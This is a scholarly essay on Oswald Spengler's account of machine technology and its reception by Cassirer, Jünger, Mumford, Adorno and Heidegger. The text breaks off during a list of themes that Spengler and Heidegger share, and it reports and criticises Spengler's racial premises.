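# Oswald Spengler and Twentieth-Century Technological Pessimism: Heidegger, Ellul and Later Critics

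## Spengler's account of technology, 1918 to 1931

Technological pessimism is the view that modern technology harms or dominates people, who can barely redirect it, if at all. Its best-known twentieth-century statements are the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's 1953 lecture "The Question Concerning Technology" and the books in which the French sociologist Jacques Ellul described modern methods as developing by a logic of their own. Historians of ideas often name Oswald Spengler as a forerunner of both men. In *Man and Technics*, a book of about a hundred pages published in Munich in 1931, Spengler argued that machine technology had escaped its makers' control and would perish with Western civilisation.

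Spengler (1880–1936) was a German schoolteacher turned independent writer. The Agadir crisis of 1911, in which Germany and France came close to war over Morocco, prompted him to start the book that made his name, *The Decline of the West*, published in two volumes in 1918 and 1922. In its opening sentence, Spengler promised to predict the course of Western history. His method, the historian David Engels explains in *Oswald Spengler and the Decline of the West*, was to compare cultures. In *Spengler Views the Machine Age*, a reviewer of a later Spengler book thought the theory had particularly gratified a defeated Germany, and complained that "decline" is too gentle a word for the German *Untergang*, which means a ruin or a cataclysm.

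### The machine in *The Decline of the West*

Spengler counted eight high cultures, among them the Egyptian, the Chinese, the Classical (Greece and Rome) and the Arabian, and rejected the idea that mankind has a single history with a single direction. He treated each culture as an organism that grows, ages and dies within about a thousand years. He called Western culture since the early Middle Ages Faustian, after the scholar in Goethe's play who bargains with the devil. He thought it was marked by a drive towards the infinite, which he found in Rembrandt's backgrounds and Beethoven's last quartets as well as in the steam engine.

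German writers had long drawn a loose moral contrast between "culture" and "civilisation". In the first volume of *The Decline of the West*, Spengler made them successive stages in the life of a people. Culture was the creative period, and it inevitably gave way to civilisation, a rigid last stage of giant cities, money and engineering. He thought the West had already reached that stage.

Technology enters this scheme through mathematics, which Spengler had taught. In *The Decline of the West* he denied that there is one mathematics to which all peoples have contributed. For a Greek, number meant magnitude, such as a length or an area, with a boundary that one could see and measure. For Descartes, Leibniz and Newton it came to mean function, a relation in which one quantity varies with another and may run on without limit. Spengler thought that the two ideas expressed different ways of experiencing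 the world, each with its own physics, and that function was not an improvement on magnitude. In his account, the Greeks had a statics of bodies, the Arabs an alchemy of substances, and only the Faustian West built a dynamics, a science of forces. Gregory Morgan Swer (2018), in *Oswald Spengler and Martin Heidegger on Modern Science, Metaphysics, and Mathematics*, finds the same emphasis on the mathematical character of modern science in Heidegger.

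If physics belongs to a culture as a style of painting does, then so do the machines that engineers build using it, and they should die out as the style does. But people outside a culture can learn its techniques, and Spengler gave no test to distinguish techniques that only one culture can sustain from those that anyone can learn.

Spengler set out a history of technology in "The Machine", the closing chapter of the second volume of *The Decline of the West*. He wrote that technique is as old as free-moving life, because an animal that moves must feed and protect itself. In his view, human theory grew out of technique and still resembles a switchboard. The scientist labels parts of nature and presses the right button to get an effect, but understands the thing itself no better than before. Spengler held that the Greeks never took machines seriously and that Hero of Alexandria's devices were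 flukes, whereas the Faustian inventor wanted mastery from the start. He dated that start to the thirteenth century, when Roger Bacon called for experiment and Petrus Peregrinus dreamed of a perpetual-motion machine. Such a machine would be a small cosmos under human command, and Spengler thought this explained why believers always suspected the devil's hand in it.

Spengler wrote that the steam engine put nature under the yoke "as a slave", and that engineers began to measure its work in horsepower. Population grew along with the machines, which made it impossible to give them up. "Faustian man has become the slave of his creation," he wrote, and he meant employers as much as workers. Everything depended on the engineer, "the priest of the machine", and industry needed perhaps a hundred thousand highly trained minds. If the most gifted people of some later generation came to care more for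 their souls than for power, he said, machine industry would stop, whatever managers and workers did.

In this chapter, though, technology is one force among several and does not decide the outcome. Spengler expected high finance to overpower industry, and Caesarism, the personal rule of strong men in the last phase of a Civilisation, to overpower finance in turn. Nine years later he made technology his whole subject.

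### The argument of *Man and Technics*

*Man and Technics* grew out of an address Spengler gave in 1931. In the preface he explained that he had taken its ideas from a larger, unfinished work on the history of man from his origins. *The Decline* had compared cultures that developed independently, whereas *Man and Technics* told a single human history ending in catastrophe. John Farrenkopf (1991) argues that Spengler had transformed his philosophy of history. He adds that scholars writing in English had not made this argument and that German scholars were generally unaware of it.

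Spengler began by rejecting two views of technology. Humanists in the tradition of Wilhelm von Humboldt judged an age by its paintings and books and considered engineering beneath their notice. Liberals and socialists, influenced by Bentham and Mill, welcomed machines because they expected them to save labour and make everyone comfortable. Spengler thought the humanists unrealistic and the liberals and socialists shallow. He predicted that even partial success for the latter's programme would lead to mass murder and suicide out of boredom.

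Spengler began by defining technics (German *Technik*) as "the tactics of all life", by which he meant any purposive way of acting in a struggle, with or without tools. In this sense a lion that outwits a gazelle has a technique, as does a diplomat, and there are techniques of making brush strokes, riding a horse and running a state. Spengler thought the procedure was what mattered, and he complained that students of prehistory stared at the objects in museums and forgot the countless processes that had left no trace.

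Spengler argued that human beings fight as beasts of prey, and he based this largely on their eyes. A cow has eyes at the sides of its head, smells danger and runs from it. A lion or a man fixes both eyes on one point, judges its distance, and in a sense already commands it. But the techniques of lions and bees belong to their species, so bees always build the same comb. Human technics is personal and inventive, and individuals learn it and improve it. Spengler traced the difference to the hand, which he supposed had appeared all at once, together with upright posture and the first tool. He dismissed Darwin's theory of slow change as suited to the English temperament. Fossils contradict him, since human ancestors walked upright long before the oldest known stone tools. The later chapters depend on the idea that man, tool in hand, rebels against nature and cannot win because he remains part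 of it, which does not require the hand to have appeared suddenly.

In Spengler's account, speech came next, in the fifth millennium BC, which would make it younger than farming. Its purpose was what he called collective doing by plan, such as digging a flint mine, building a seagoing ship, or moving a capstone of more than a hundred tons. Planning the work now became separate from carrying it out. Spengler concluded that some people are born to command and others to obey, which he presented as fact with little argument.

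Spengler argued that organisation took away the freedom of leaders and led alike, and that it started a process central to the rest of the book. Tame animals need fodder, growing fodder takes draught animals, draught animals need pens, and transporting timber for the pens requires roads. Every invention makes further inventions both possible and necessary, and every satisfied wish awakens a thousand others. Spengler therefore held that technics never saves labour. It requires more workers, the population grows, and the predator who penned up other animals ends up in a cage of his own making, which Spengler symbolised with the human house.

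Spengler's account is most persuasive here because the argument doesn't depend on his view of man as a beast of prey or on his idea of destiny. Techniques presuppose one another, each solution creates new dependencies, and no inventor foresees the effects of his work. Synthetic indigo disrupted living conditions in whole countries, and hydroelectric power devalued Europe's old coal districts and the people who lived there. Spengler remarked that no inventor would have held back either discovery out of concern for such results.

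The last chapter returns to the Faustian West and its monk-inventors, whom Spengler now set beside the Vikings. Norsemen had sailed to Iceland, Greenland and North America. In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, he argued, Robert Grosseteste, Roger Bacon and Albertus Magnus (strictly speaking, friars and a bishop) raided physics with the same hunger for booty. Their theories were working hypotheses that only had to be practical, and their experiments put nature on the rack. They believed that they wanted to know God, but Spengler thought they were after the hidden force in things. He saw in the pursuit of perpetual motion a wish to build a world of one's own and be its God. He called the drive behind all this will to power, Nietzsche's term for a basic urge to grow and dominate.

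Spengler wrote that man had rebelled against nature and that the machine was now rebelling against "Nordic Man". In his image, the lord of the world ends as a fallen charioteer dragged behind his own horses. He drew on concrete observations, writing that most of the great forests had been turned into newsprint within a few decades, and he thought their loss was changing the climate. The bison had almost disappeared, and the big cities were so full of cars that walking was faster. He also wrote that people could no longer look at a waterfall without thinking of electric power, or at grazing cattle without estimating the meat. He held that neither the leaders nor the workers could change any of this, because machine technology had grown out of a spiritual necessity and was ripening towards its end.

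Three developments convinced Spengler that the end had begun. The first was that gifted people were abandoning technical work. He said the ablest young men had gone into engineering for fifty years but now preferred sport, occultism, Indian philosophy or remote parts of the world. He had only supposed this in 1922, but in 1931 he stated it as fact, saying that every big employer had noticed a decline in recruits. He gave no figures and named no employer.

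Workers, meanwhile, were rebelling through sabotage, strikes and suicide. Spengler thought they blamed the owners for a role the machine had assigned them. He believed the masses could not keep industry going without leaders, and that if the leaders fled, the millions industry fed would be lost.

Spengler considered "treason to technics" the gravest development of all, by which he meant that the West was giving its methods away to non-white peoples. In his account, Western Europe and North America owed their power, and their workers' high wages, to a monopoly of industry. Towards the end of the nineteenth century, they began to teach their methods to all comers and to build factories abroad for bigger profits. Japan learned these methods within thirty years and beat Russia in war. He believed low-wage competition would now ruin the white worker, and he saw the unemployment of 1931 as the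 first stage.

This argument rests on a racial hierarchy. Spengler divided the world into "white" peoples, who held the "unassailable privileges" of industry, and "coloured" peoples, among whom he counted the Russians and some southern and south-eastern Europeans. He thought the second group was clever and cunning but had no inner need for machines. He predicted that they would use technology as a weapon against the West and then discard it like a branch picked up in the woods. He offered no evidence for this, and his own account of Japan counts against it. He said the Japanese had mastered industry within a generation and perhaps surpassed their teachers, which hardly suggests that industry meant nothing to them. Without the hierarchy, all that remains is his forecast that production will move to where wages are low, which gives no reason to expect machines to disappear.

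The charge of treason also conflicts with the rest of the book, which holds that nobody could have steered the development of technology. Treason implies a choice, and if the Western peoples could have chosen to keep their methods to themselves, then somebody could have steered that development. If they had no such choice, they made no mistake for Spengler to complain of.

Spengler was certain that the railways and skyscrapers would one day lie as forgotten as the palaces of Memphis and Babylon. He reminded his readers of Achilles, who preferred a short life full of deeds to a long and empty one. Their duty, in the words of Atkinson's 1932 translation of *Man and Technics*, was to "hold on to the lost position, without hope, without rescue". As a model of greatness and good breeding, he offered a Roman soldier whose bones excavators had found in front of a door in Pompeii. The soldier had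 died at his post during the eruption of Vesuvius because his superiors forgot to relieve him.

### Six claims

Without its prehistory the argument comes down to six claims, and a later writer may hold some of them without the others.

1. Technics is a way of acting, not a stock of tools.
2. Technical thinking turns nature into a resource, so that people see a waterfall as electric power.
3. Nobody can steer the development of technology.
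4. The makers of the machine now serve it.
5. Machine technology belongs to one civilisation and will die with it.
6. There is no way out, and the only worthy response is steadfastness.

Claims 3 and 4 come close to what later writers call autonomous technology, the idea that technology develops by its own logic rather than by human choice. The American political theorist Langdon Winner later drew on Spengler in his study of it. Claim 5 is the most distinctive to Spengler, and it depends on the theory of self-enclosed cultures from *The Decline* and the racial premises of 1931. The definition in claim 1 doesn't support it, since tactics that all animals share can hardly belong to the West alone. Spengler addressed this by distinguishing technics in general from the machine technics of one culture. Claim 6 follows only if one accepts claims 3 and 5, so a reader who agrees with Spengler about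 the waterfall can still look for a remedy.

### The charge of pessimism

Some of Spengler's first readers took the book for an indictment of technology. The architect Fritz Schumacher (1931), lecturing in Hamburg that October, said that for Spengler technology was the curse of the age. But Spengler used the word "curse" for the insatiable will of the human beast of prey, and in the same sentence he called that will the source of the creature's greatness.

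Two modern scholars have challenged the label "pessimist" much more strongly. The philosopher Ian James Kidd argued in 2012 that Spengler answered, in *Man and Technics*, the critics who had called *The Decline* pessimistic. On Kidd's reading, Spengler made technics part of human nature and so affirmed technology as something that modern Europe could not do without. In *Reactionary Modernism* (1984), the historian Jeffrey Herf had already counted Spengler among the "reactionary modernists", thinkers of the Weimar Republic, the German democracy of 1918 to 1933, who combined anti-liberal politics with enthusiasm for technology.

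Spengler's text combines admiration for technology with contempt for equality, liberalism and Marxism. He mocked literary people who rated a novel above an aircraft engine. He compared the inventor whose machine runs for the first time with Columbus sighting land and with the Prussian commander Moltke watching his guns close the ring at Sedan. His political contempt runs from the first chapter to the last.

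The closing pages are harder to reconcile with either Kidd's reading or Herf's category. Kidd's reading explains why Spengler did not want fewer machines and had no patience with people who hoped to escape them, but it cannot give the machine a future, because Spengler thought it had none. He ruled out both return and renunciation, and wrote that "optimism is cowardice". Herf's category is difficult to apply because a nationalist who hopes to use technology for a German revival has to believe that it will go on working. By 1931 Spengler thought that the best minds were deserting technology and that its secrets were already in the hands of the West's enemies. He was fully a technological pessimist, since he believed that the machine had come to dominate human beings and that they could do nothing to redirect it. Yet he admired technology and did not think it was bad, even though he expected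 it to destroy the people who had made it. He could recommend only the conduct of the soldier at Pompeii, who stayed at his post although this saved nobody.

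## The first responses: Cassirer, Jünger, Mumford and Adorno, 1930 to 1941

Spengler's early readers accepted much of his description of machine civilisation but disagreed about what followed from it. The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer and the American critic Lewis Mumford held that people could still redirect technology. The writer Ernst Jünger agreed with Spengler that they could not, and urged his readers to welcome technology. The philosopher Theodor Adorno objected that Spengler had seen real domination and mistaken it for a law of history.

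### Fate or freedom

Cassirer (1874–1945) had argued in three volumes published between 1923 and 1929 that people experience reality only through the worlds they build with symbolic forms, such as language, myth and science. *Form and Technology* (Cassirer, 1930) extended this approach to technology. It came out a year before *Man and Technics*, so it could respond only to *The Decline of the West*, where Spengler had already called Faustian man the slave of his creation.

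Cassirer did not mention Spengler in the essay, but Gusejnova (2006), in *Concepts of culture and technology in Germany, 1916-1933*, argues that he saw Spengler as an important opponent and reversed his propositions in detail. Mickevičius (2019), in *Heideggerio technikos filosofijos formavimosi kontekstas* (a study of the background to Heidegger's philosophy of technology), also reads the essay as a reply to Spengler's fatalism. The opening supports them, since Cassirer remarked there that many people considered subjection to technology the inevitable fate of modern culture. But fatalism was common in Weimar Germany, and the critics of technology he discussed by name were Ludwig Klages, Georg Simmel and Walther Rathenau. The essay certainly answers Spengler's position, and it is reasonable to infer that Cassirer had Spengler himself in mind.

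Cassirer thought that most people who praised or cursed technology made the mistake of adding up its good and bad effects before asking what it was. Wilhelm von Humboldt had said that language is an activity rather than a finished product, and Cassirer said the same of technology. He therefore thought that understanding technology required studying the activity of making rather than its products.

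Cassirer therefore went back to the simplest tools and compared them with magic. A magician tries to get a result at once by wishing for it, with a word or an image. A toolmaker has to set the goal aside and work on the tool first. The tool comes between the will and its goal much as the middle term of a syllogism comes between the first premise and the conclusion. It also works only if its maker respects how wood or stone behaves, and Cassirer quoted Francis Bacon's rule that one conquers nature only by obeying it. He thought that people learned in this way that causes operate regardless of what anyone wishes, and that they themselves are agents who can change things.

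In Cassirer's account, technology produces freedom because the laws of nature, though fixed, leave a great deal open. Scientists study what exists, while inventors look for what else is possible. His example was flight, which engineers achieved only when they gave up imitating the moving wings of birds. He also argued that the mind gains new strength against a power that determines it by understanding that power. This second argument is weaker, because someone can understand such a power perfectly and still be unable to resist it.

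Cassirer conceded a good deal to the critics. He accepted that a craftsman recognises himself in his work, while in a factory the machine takes over the purpose of the work and the worker becomes a fragment of the process. Rathenau, an industrialist and statesman, had estimated that useless and harmful goods occupied about a third of the world's industry, and had described a cycle in which every satisfied need creates new ones. This is very like the chain of inventions and wants that Spengler would describe in 1931. Cassirer wrote that as long as one looks only at effects, the verdict on technology is "without appeal". But he denied that these effects belonged to the essence of technology. Following Rathenau, he attributed them to a particular economic order in a particular historical situation. Correcting them would take a new will rather than more engineering, and technology could "only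 ever be a servant, never a leader" in forming that will. He called this task the "ethicization" of technology.

Cassirer shared Spengler's first claim, that technology is a way of acting. He accepted the fourth, that the makers now serve the machine, as a description of his own time, but denied that this was inevitable. He rejected the claims that nobody can steer technology and that there is no way out. The fifth claim, that machine technology belongs to one civilisation and will die with it, does not fit his theory either, because he considered toolmaking as universal among humans as speech.

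His evidence that technology frees people comes from a person who sets a goal and makes something to reach it, and he did not show how this applies to factory workers, whose goals other people have set and whom he used as his evidence of servitude. He accepted that technology would have to be condemned if its growth necessarily enslaved people, but he offered no way to find out whether it does. He also did not say who was to supply the new will.

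The English Dominican friar Victor White made a similar case against *Man and Technics* itself in *Spengler Views the Machine Age*, his review of the German edition for the Catholic journal *Blackfriars*. White found the topic hackneyed and the diagnosis hardly original, but he agreed with Spengler that the problem of machines is only an extreme form of a much older problem about all technical activity. He also agreed that machines were ruining mankind, and he blamed this on people letting mechanical development run on without moral control. He complained that Spengler never asked whether the ruin came from machines as such or from the circumstances of the existing machine age. Cassirer's defence rests on the same distinction.

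White allowed that history may show recurring patterns, since most people seldom use their free will. But he objected that Spengler had turned a pattern into a necessity, which he compared to seeing a bus follow the tram route and calling the bus a tram. He also found a contradiction in Spengler's picture of human beings, who could choose their methods but not their ends. White thought this turned the will to power into "a determination to be overpowered". He believed that it is natural for man to be artificial, so tools do not set him at war with nature. He regretted Spengler's fatalism because he thought Spengler's research into how past civilisations decayed might have taught people how to save their own.

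### Destiny as a programme

Ernst Jünger (1895–1998) fought on the Western Front as an infantry lieutenant and became famous for his war memoir *In Storms of Steel* (1920). According to Mickevičius's summary, he argued in the essay "Total Mobilisation" (1930) that the First World War differed from earlier wars because it drew in the whole of society and all its activities, not only a class of soldiers. Societies continued to organise themselves this way after the war.

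Jünger (1932), in *Der Arbeiter* (*The Worker*), made this into a theory of the age. He used "the worker" to mean a *Gestalt*, a figure or form that stamps everyone living in a period, whether they work in a laboratory, a mine or an office. The term does not refer to a social class. He called technology the mobilisation of the world through this figure. In the English translation, he writes that "there is no situation that cannot be grasped as work". He wrote that farmland worked with machines and fertilised with factory-made nitrogen is no longer the same soil. He thought technology breaks up inherited values and ranks, but he expected it to create a new order in the end. Mickevičius classes this as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by itself and shapes human life.

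Up to this point Jünger is close to Spengler, but they disagree about how people should respond. In a 1963 preface, Jünger explained that he had looked for a standpoint from which one could both understand events and welcome them, despite their danger. He despised the middle-class wish for security. He held that a force's freedom corresponds exactly to the obligation laid on it, and that "dominion and service are one and the same". Cassirer had used a similar-sounding phrase, "freedom through bondage", taken from the philosopher of technology Friedrich Dessauer. But Cassirer hoped that people who depend on one another's work would become a free community, whereas Jünger took the army as his model for every social order.

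Jünger accepted Spengler's third claim in full and turned the fourth from a complaint into an ideal. He also agreed that there was no going back. He wrote that his readers had been born into a "landscape of ice and fire" that called for a warrior's scepticism, an attitude close to that of Spengler's soldier at Pompeii. That soldier defends a lost position, but Jünger could expect his worker to rule soon because he rejected the fifth claim. He thought the figure of the worker belonged to the whole planet, not to the West or any nation. In a 1978 letter he recalled that this had displeased both the right and the left, and that a review in the Nazi Party newspaper had warned him that he was entering the "zone of head shots".

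Jünger's programme has the same flaw as Spengler's charge of treason. If nobody steers technology, welcoming or rejecting it doesn't change the outcome. Yet in 1963 Jünger claimed that if the great political actors had followed the principles of his book, they would have avoided much that was senseless and probably done what was necessary without armed force, which implies that they could have steered technology after all. The only reason he gave for thinking that the coming order would be a good one was that it was coming.

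Giugni (2015), in *Antimodernismus und Technik*, calls Jünger the writer on the Weimar right most clearly influenced by Spengler's ideas. But in a note written about thirty years after *The Worker*, Jünger honoured Spengler as a mind of high rank without naming anything he had taken from him. According to the note, which appears in English in *Spengler and the Peasantry* (2020), Spengler wrote to him about the book on 25 September 1932, in a letter later published in Spengler's correspondence. Spengler judged the book from an anti-Marxist standpoint and cited the peasant and his future as an objection to it.

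Jünger considered that standpoint outdated and added that the objection contradicted Spengler's own system, since every imperial power, from Rome to England, had sacrificed its peasantry. He expected a world state in which robots and automatons would do the rough work and the distinction between "white" and "coloured" labour, on which Spengler had based his forecast of Western ruin, would disappear. The letter proves that Spengler knew *The Worker*, but it came too late to show what Jünger had learned from him. "Total Mobilisation" appeared before *Man and Technics*, so it cannot derive from it. Herf gave the two men neighbouring chapters in his study of reactionary modernism, but his category suits Jünger better, because Jünger expected the machines to keep running.

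### Choice and domination

In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), Mumford (1895–1990), like Spengler, traced modern technology to the Middle Ages rather than the Industrial Revolution. Spengler saw fate in this origin, but Mumford concluded that moral, economic and political choices, rather than machines, had determined the industrial economy. If a culture's choices prepared the way for the machine, later choices can change its role.

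Mumford supported this by dividing the history of the machine into three overlapping phases, in a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Lewis Mumford on the Evolution of Technology from Eotechnic to Paleotechnic*. People relied mainly on wood, wind and water in the eotechnic phase, on coal and iron in the paleotechnic, and on electricity and new alloys in the neotechnic. Mumford credited the Scottish planner Patrick Geddes with discovering that industrial civilisation had two contrasting phases. This counts against Spengler, who treated machine technology as one thing with a single life. If the evils of the factory town belong to one phase, they are not grounds for condemning machinery in general.

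The phases alone do not prove that anyone is in control, since an uncontrolled process can also pass through stages. Mumford's case depends on his claim about choices. With it he rejected Spengler's third and sixth claims and kept only the medieval origin from the fifth. Halton's *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford* quotes a later passage in which Mumford described all his major books as attempts to understand the "repeated miscarriages of mind" that had held back every historic civilisation. Like Spengler, he compared civilisations and found a recurrent failure, but the word "miscarriages" implies that the failure might have been avoided.

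Adorno (1903–1969) belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of social theorists who drew on Marx and had left Germany when the Nazis took power. He published "Spengler Today" in 1941, while in exile in the United States. In 1950 he reworked it as "Spengler after the Decline", which he later included in his essay collection *Prisms*. Both versions deal mainly with *The Decline of the West*. Adorno thought Spengler's critics had evaded him rather than refuted him, and he tried to do better by granting that many of Spengler's forecasts had come true.

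Adorno objected mainly that Spengler presented the rule of some people over others as a law that every culture obeys as it ages. Such rule works through institutions that have a history and that benefit somebody. Spengler thus ignores who rules and at whose expense, and people who might have changed their condition learn that they can only submit to it. Paulsen (2023), in *Decline of the West and Dialectic of Enlightenment*, argues that Adorno was mainly criticizing Spengler's relativism. Spengler denied that any truths about how people ought to live hold across cultures, and without such truths nobody can call domination wrong. The criticism applies equally to *Man and Technics*, which divides people into born leaders and born followers.

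Adorno credited Spengler chiefly with political foresight. He wrote in 1950 that Spengler's force becomes visible when one compares his theses with the most recent events. Giugni takes Adorno to mean the Second World War, which Spengler seemed to have predicted when he described Caesarism as an age of formless violence. She also points to Spengler's warnings that democracy could turn into its opposite and that the press, supposedly an instrument of freedom, could be used to manipulate the masses.

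Adorno also wrote that Spengler saw "something of the dual character of enlightenment", meaning that the reason that frees people from nature and superstition also gives them the means to dominate nature and one another. Immanen (2021) quotes this in *Days of the Cavemen?*, along with a 1941 letter in which Adorno told his colleague Max Horkheimer that he hoped the Spengler essay would be real preparatory work for their joint project. They later wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, whose subject is that dual character. Immanen concludes that, despite his harsh polemics, Adorno tried to make the analysis of Caesarism serve progressive ends. Adorno's debt to Spengler is easier to establish than Jünger's because an essay and a letter document it.

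Adorno could therefore accept two of Spengler's claims as descriptions of a society built on domination: the second, that technical thinking turns nature into a resource, and the fourth, that people have come to serve what they made. He rejected the third because he thought that what looks like destiny is something people do to one another. He did not hope to restore the old culture either. He ended the later version of the essay by placing his hope in a utopia silently contained in the image of decline, without saying how anyone might bring it about.

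## Heidegger and Spengler, 1920 to 1953

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) left much more evidence than Jünger did of having read Spengler, and most of it is hostile. He taught philosophy at Marburg and Freiburg, and made his name with *Being and Time* (1927), in which he asked what it means for anything to be. He came to think that people live by different answers to this question at different times in history. Spengler claimed in his best-seller to have found the pattern of history, so Heidegger had good reason to argue with him.

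### What Heidegger wrote about Spengler

In 1920, Heidegger lectured on the first volume of *The Decline of the West*, then a recent best-seller. *Technology and the End of Western Civilisation* (Swer 2019) cites his correspondence with the philosopher Karl Jaspers as the source for this. *The Tragedy of the Political* (Johnson 2023), a dissertation on Heidegger and the German right, collects Heidegger's remarks on Spengler from the next two decades.

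In the 1920s Heidegger criticized Spengler's view of history but said little about his view of machines. He thought that anyone who calculates the future of a culture treats human life as a process that runs by itself, with nothing for anyone to decide. In a 1923 course he wrote that in Spengler "inauthentic historical consciousness has thought itself through to the end". Two years later, in lectures at Kassel, he called the method "a botany disguised as history". He also feared that it would lead readers to measure their own work against past cultures and give up. Johnson argues that Heidegger developed his own account of history partly in opposition to Spengler. In that account people inherit their possibilities but have to choose which to take up.

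Heidegger first discussed Spengler's view of technology in his 1929–30 lecture course, *The Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics*. He summarised *The Decline* as "the decline of life in and through spirit". On Spengler's account, he explained, reason had created technology, the economy, world trade and the modern city, and these were now turning against life. Johnson calls this an approving nod and sees in it an influence on Heidegger's later critique of technology. But Heidegger was summarising four diagnoses of the age, the others being those of Ludwig Klages, Max Scheler and Leopold Ziegler. He traced all four to Nietzsche, and objected that such diagnoses give people a role in world history without affecting them. Still, the summary shows that he had noticed what Spengler said about technology before *Man and Technics* appeared.

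Heidegger made a harsher remark in the *Black Notebooks*, the private journals that he kept from 1931 and that began to appear in print in 2014. Grande Sánchez (2025), in *La concepción de la técnica en los Cuadernos Negros de Martin Heidegger*, reports that Heidegger called Spengler's view of technology "negative idolatry" and Jünger's "positive idolatry". On this reading, Heidegger thought that both men bowed to technology, Spengler in despair and Jünger in service, and so strengthened its hold. However, Christian Fuchs, in *Anti-Semitism, Anti-Marxism, and Technophobia*, lists Spengler, along with Jünger, peasants and forests, among the few things that Heidegger treated favourably in the notebooks of 1942 to 1948.

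None of this proves that Heidegger read *Man and Technics*. Grande Sánchez explains the phrase "negative idolatry" by summarising that book, but the connection appears to be his own. The guess is reasonable, because Spengler was not negative about technics in the first volume of *The Decline*, where he urged young people to take it up instead of lyric poetry. But the phrase would fit the 1922 chapter on the machine equally well. Swer writes that Heidegger was familiar with all of Spengler's work, but cites no evidence that this included the 1931 book. Mickevičius notes that Heidegger did not refer to it in detail when he discussed technology. Heidegger had lectured on Spengler and followed Jünger closely, so he probably did read this short book on the same subject, but its influence on him is not documented.

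The Italian philosopher Franco Volpi wrote an essay of about forty pages on Heidegger as a reader of Spengler, "Heidegger lettore edito e inedito di Spengler" (1991). Its title suggests that it covers both published and unpublished evidence. Swer, who argues for a closer connection between Heidegger and Spengler, does not list the essay in his references. Volpi's essay was published more than twenty years before the *Black Notebooks*, so it cannot settle what Heidegger meant by idolatry.

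### The argument of "The Question Concerning Technology"

Heidegger presented his mature view of technology in four lectures to a club in Bremen on 1 December 1949, as Babich recounts in *Constellating Technology*. He reworked part of them for his 1953 lecture.

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger started from a definition that everyone accepts, that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. He called these the instrumental and anthropological definitions, and held that they belong together because human beings set ends and make the means to them. He granted that the definition is correct even for modern technology, since a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine is as much a means as a sawmill in the Black Forest. He thought this view leads people to suppose that everything depends on handling technology properly, and to want to master it all the more urgently as it threatens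 to slip out of their control.

Heidegger distinguished what is correct from what is true. A statement can be correct about a thing without identifying what makes it the thing it is. To reach what is true, he asked what a means is. A means brings something about, so he turned to Aristotle's four causes, using a silver chalice as his example. The silver, the shape, the ritual that the chalice serves and the silversmith are together responsible for its appearing. Heidegger concluded that making is a way of revealing, or bringing something out of concealment. He pointed out that the Greek word *techne* referred to a kind of knowledge, and to the arts as well as crafts.

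Modern technology also reveals things, but Heidegger thought it does so by making a demand on them. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas a modern power system requires nature to supply energy that people can extract, store and distribute. A stretch of land then appears as a coalfield, and farming becomes what he called a mechanised food industry. He called things that appear this way standing-reserve (*Bestand*), stock on call for further use. An airliner waiting on the runway counts only as available transport, although it looks like an independent object. Babich illustrates the point with the sawhorse on which Heidegger cut wood at his cabin. The sawhorse can be used with different saws or as a table leg, but a parked car lacks this independence because it is useful only within a network of roads and fuel stations.

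Heidegger called this way of revealing enframing (*Gestell*). The German word usually means a rack or a frame, and Babich adds that the related *Gestellung* means a muster, as when an army calls up its men. Enframing is not itself a machine, and although people do the mining and the ordering, they never decided that nature should appear to them as something to order. Heidegger argued in *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays* that enframing was already at work in mathematical physics, which presented nature as "a coherence of forces calculable in advance" almost two centuries before machine technology. Engineers could later treat nature as a store of energy because physicists had learned to see it that way.

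Heidegger called enframing the danger because people who treat everything as stock end up as stock themselves, and he gave the talk of "human resources" as an example. Meanwhile they imagine that they are lords of the earth. Worse, enframing drives out other ways of revealing and hides the fact that it is only one of them. These effects concerned him more than lethal machines did.

He then quoted lines by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin saying that the saving power grows where the danger is. He reasoned that enframing, as a way of revealing, cannot happen without human beings. Whoever notices this has discovered that people are more than stock, and may become open to other ways of revealing. Heidegger hoped that art might help bring this about, but promised nothing. The step from noticing to openness is weak, because a person may understand that enframing is one way of revealing among others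 and still have no access to another.

### The waterfall and the Rhine

Spengler and Heidegger match most closely on running water. Mickevičius compares Spengler's remarks in *Man and Technics* about seeing a waterfall as electric power and a herd as meat with Heidegger's description of the power plant on the Rhine. The plant makes the river supply pressure to turn turbines, which drive the machines that generate current for the grid. Heidegger contrasted the plant with the old wooden bridge that had joined the banks for centuries. He wrote that the river is built into the plant, and that it is now a supplier of water pressure because of what the plant is. He anticipated the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answered that perhaps it is, but only as something the holiday industry has on order for its tour groups.

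After water, both men turn to farming, and both describe forests that end up as newspapers. Heidegger's example is a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather did but now works for the paper industry, whether he knows it or not. Spengler's word for the stock of meat, *Fleischbestand*, contains *Bestand*, which Heidegger made into a technical term. This coincidence means little, since *Bestand* is everyday German for stock. The more important similarity is that both writers were concerned less with the number of machines than with how things appear to people who live among machines.

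But Spengler was describing a habit of mind. His observer converts the waterfall "in thought", and somebody else could still simply enjoy it. Heidegger was describing the conditions under which anything can count as a river at all. For Heidegger, the Rhine belongs to the power plant whatever the person on the bank is thinking, even when that person is a tourist who has come to admire it.

Spengler and Heidegger also disagreed about whether modern technology broke with the past. Spengler thought that man, a beast of prey, had been exploiting nature ever since he first penned up cattle, and that generating electricity from a waterfall was only the latest stage of this. Heidegger sharply distinguished the peasant, who entrusted seed to the soil and watched over its growth, from the modern food industry. Spengler would have dismissed this as an idyll, with some justification. A miller who dams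 a stream to make a millpond is also storing energy, so the break between old and new technology is less sharp than Heidegger's example of the windmill suggests.

Jünger is better documented than Spengler as a source for Heidegger's passage. In *The Worker*, he described a single movement that includes fields, mine shafts and dams that hold back rivers and seas. Mickevičius agrees with scholars who think that such passages influenced the lecture. Heidegger acknowledged that Jünger's "descriptions" had given the lecture a lasting stimulus. Nobody in this debate cites a comparable acknowledgement of Spengler.

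### The dispute over influence

The philosopher Tom Rockmore nevertheless called Spengler's influence on Heidegger's theory of technology obvious. In a passage from his 1992 book on Heidegger and Nazism, which Swer quotes in full, he listed six themes that the two men share:

- the link between technology, culture and history
- the analysis of technology through the concept of the instrument
- struggle, including technological struggle, as ennobling
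- care as directed towards the future
- the conviction that history has reached a turning point in which technology plays a main part
- a condemnation of our enslavement by machines

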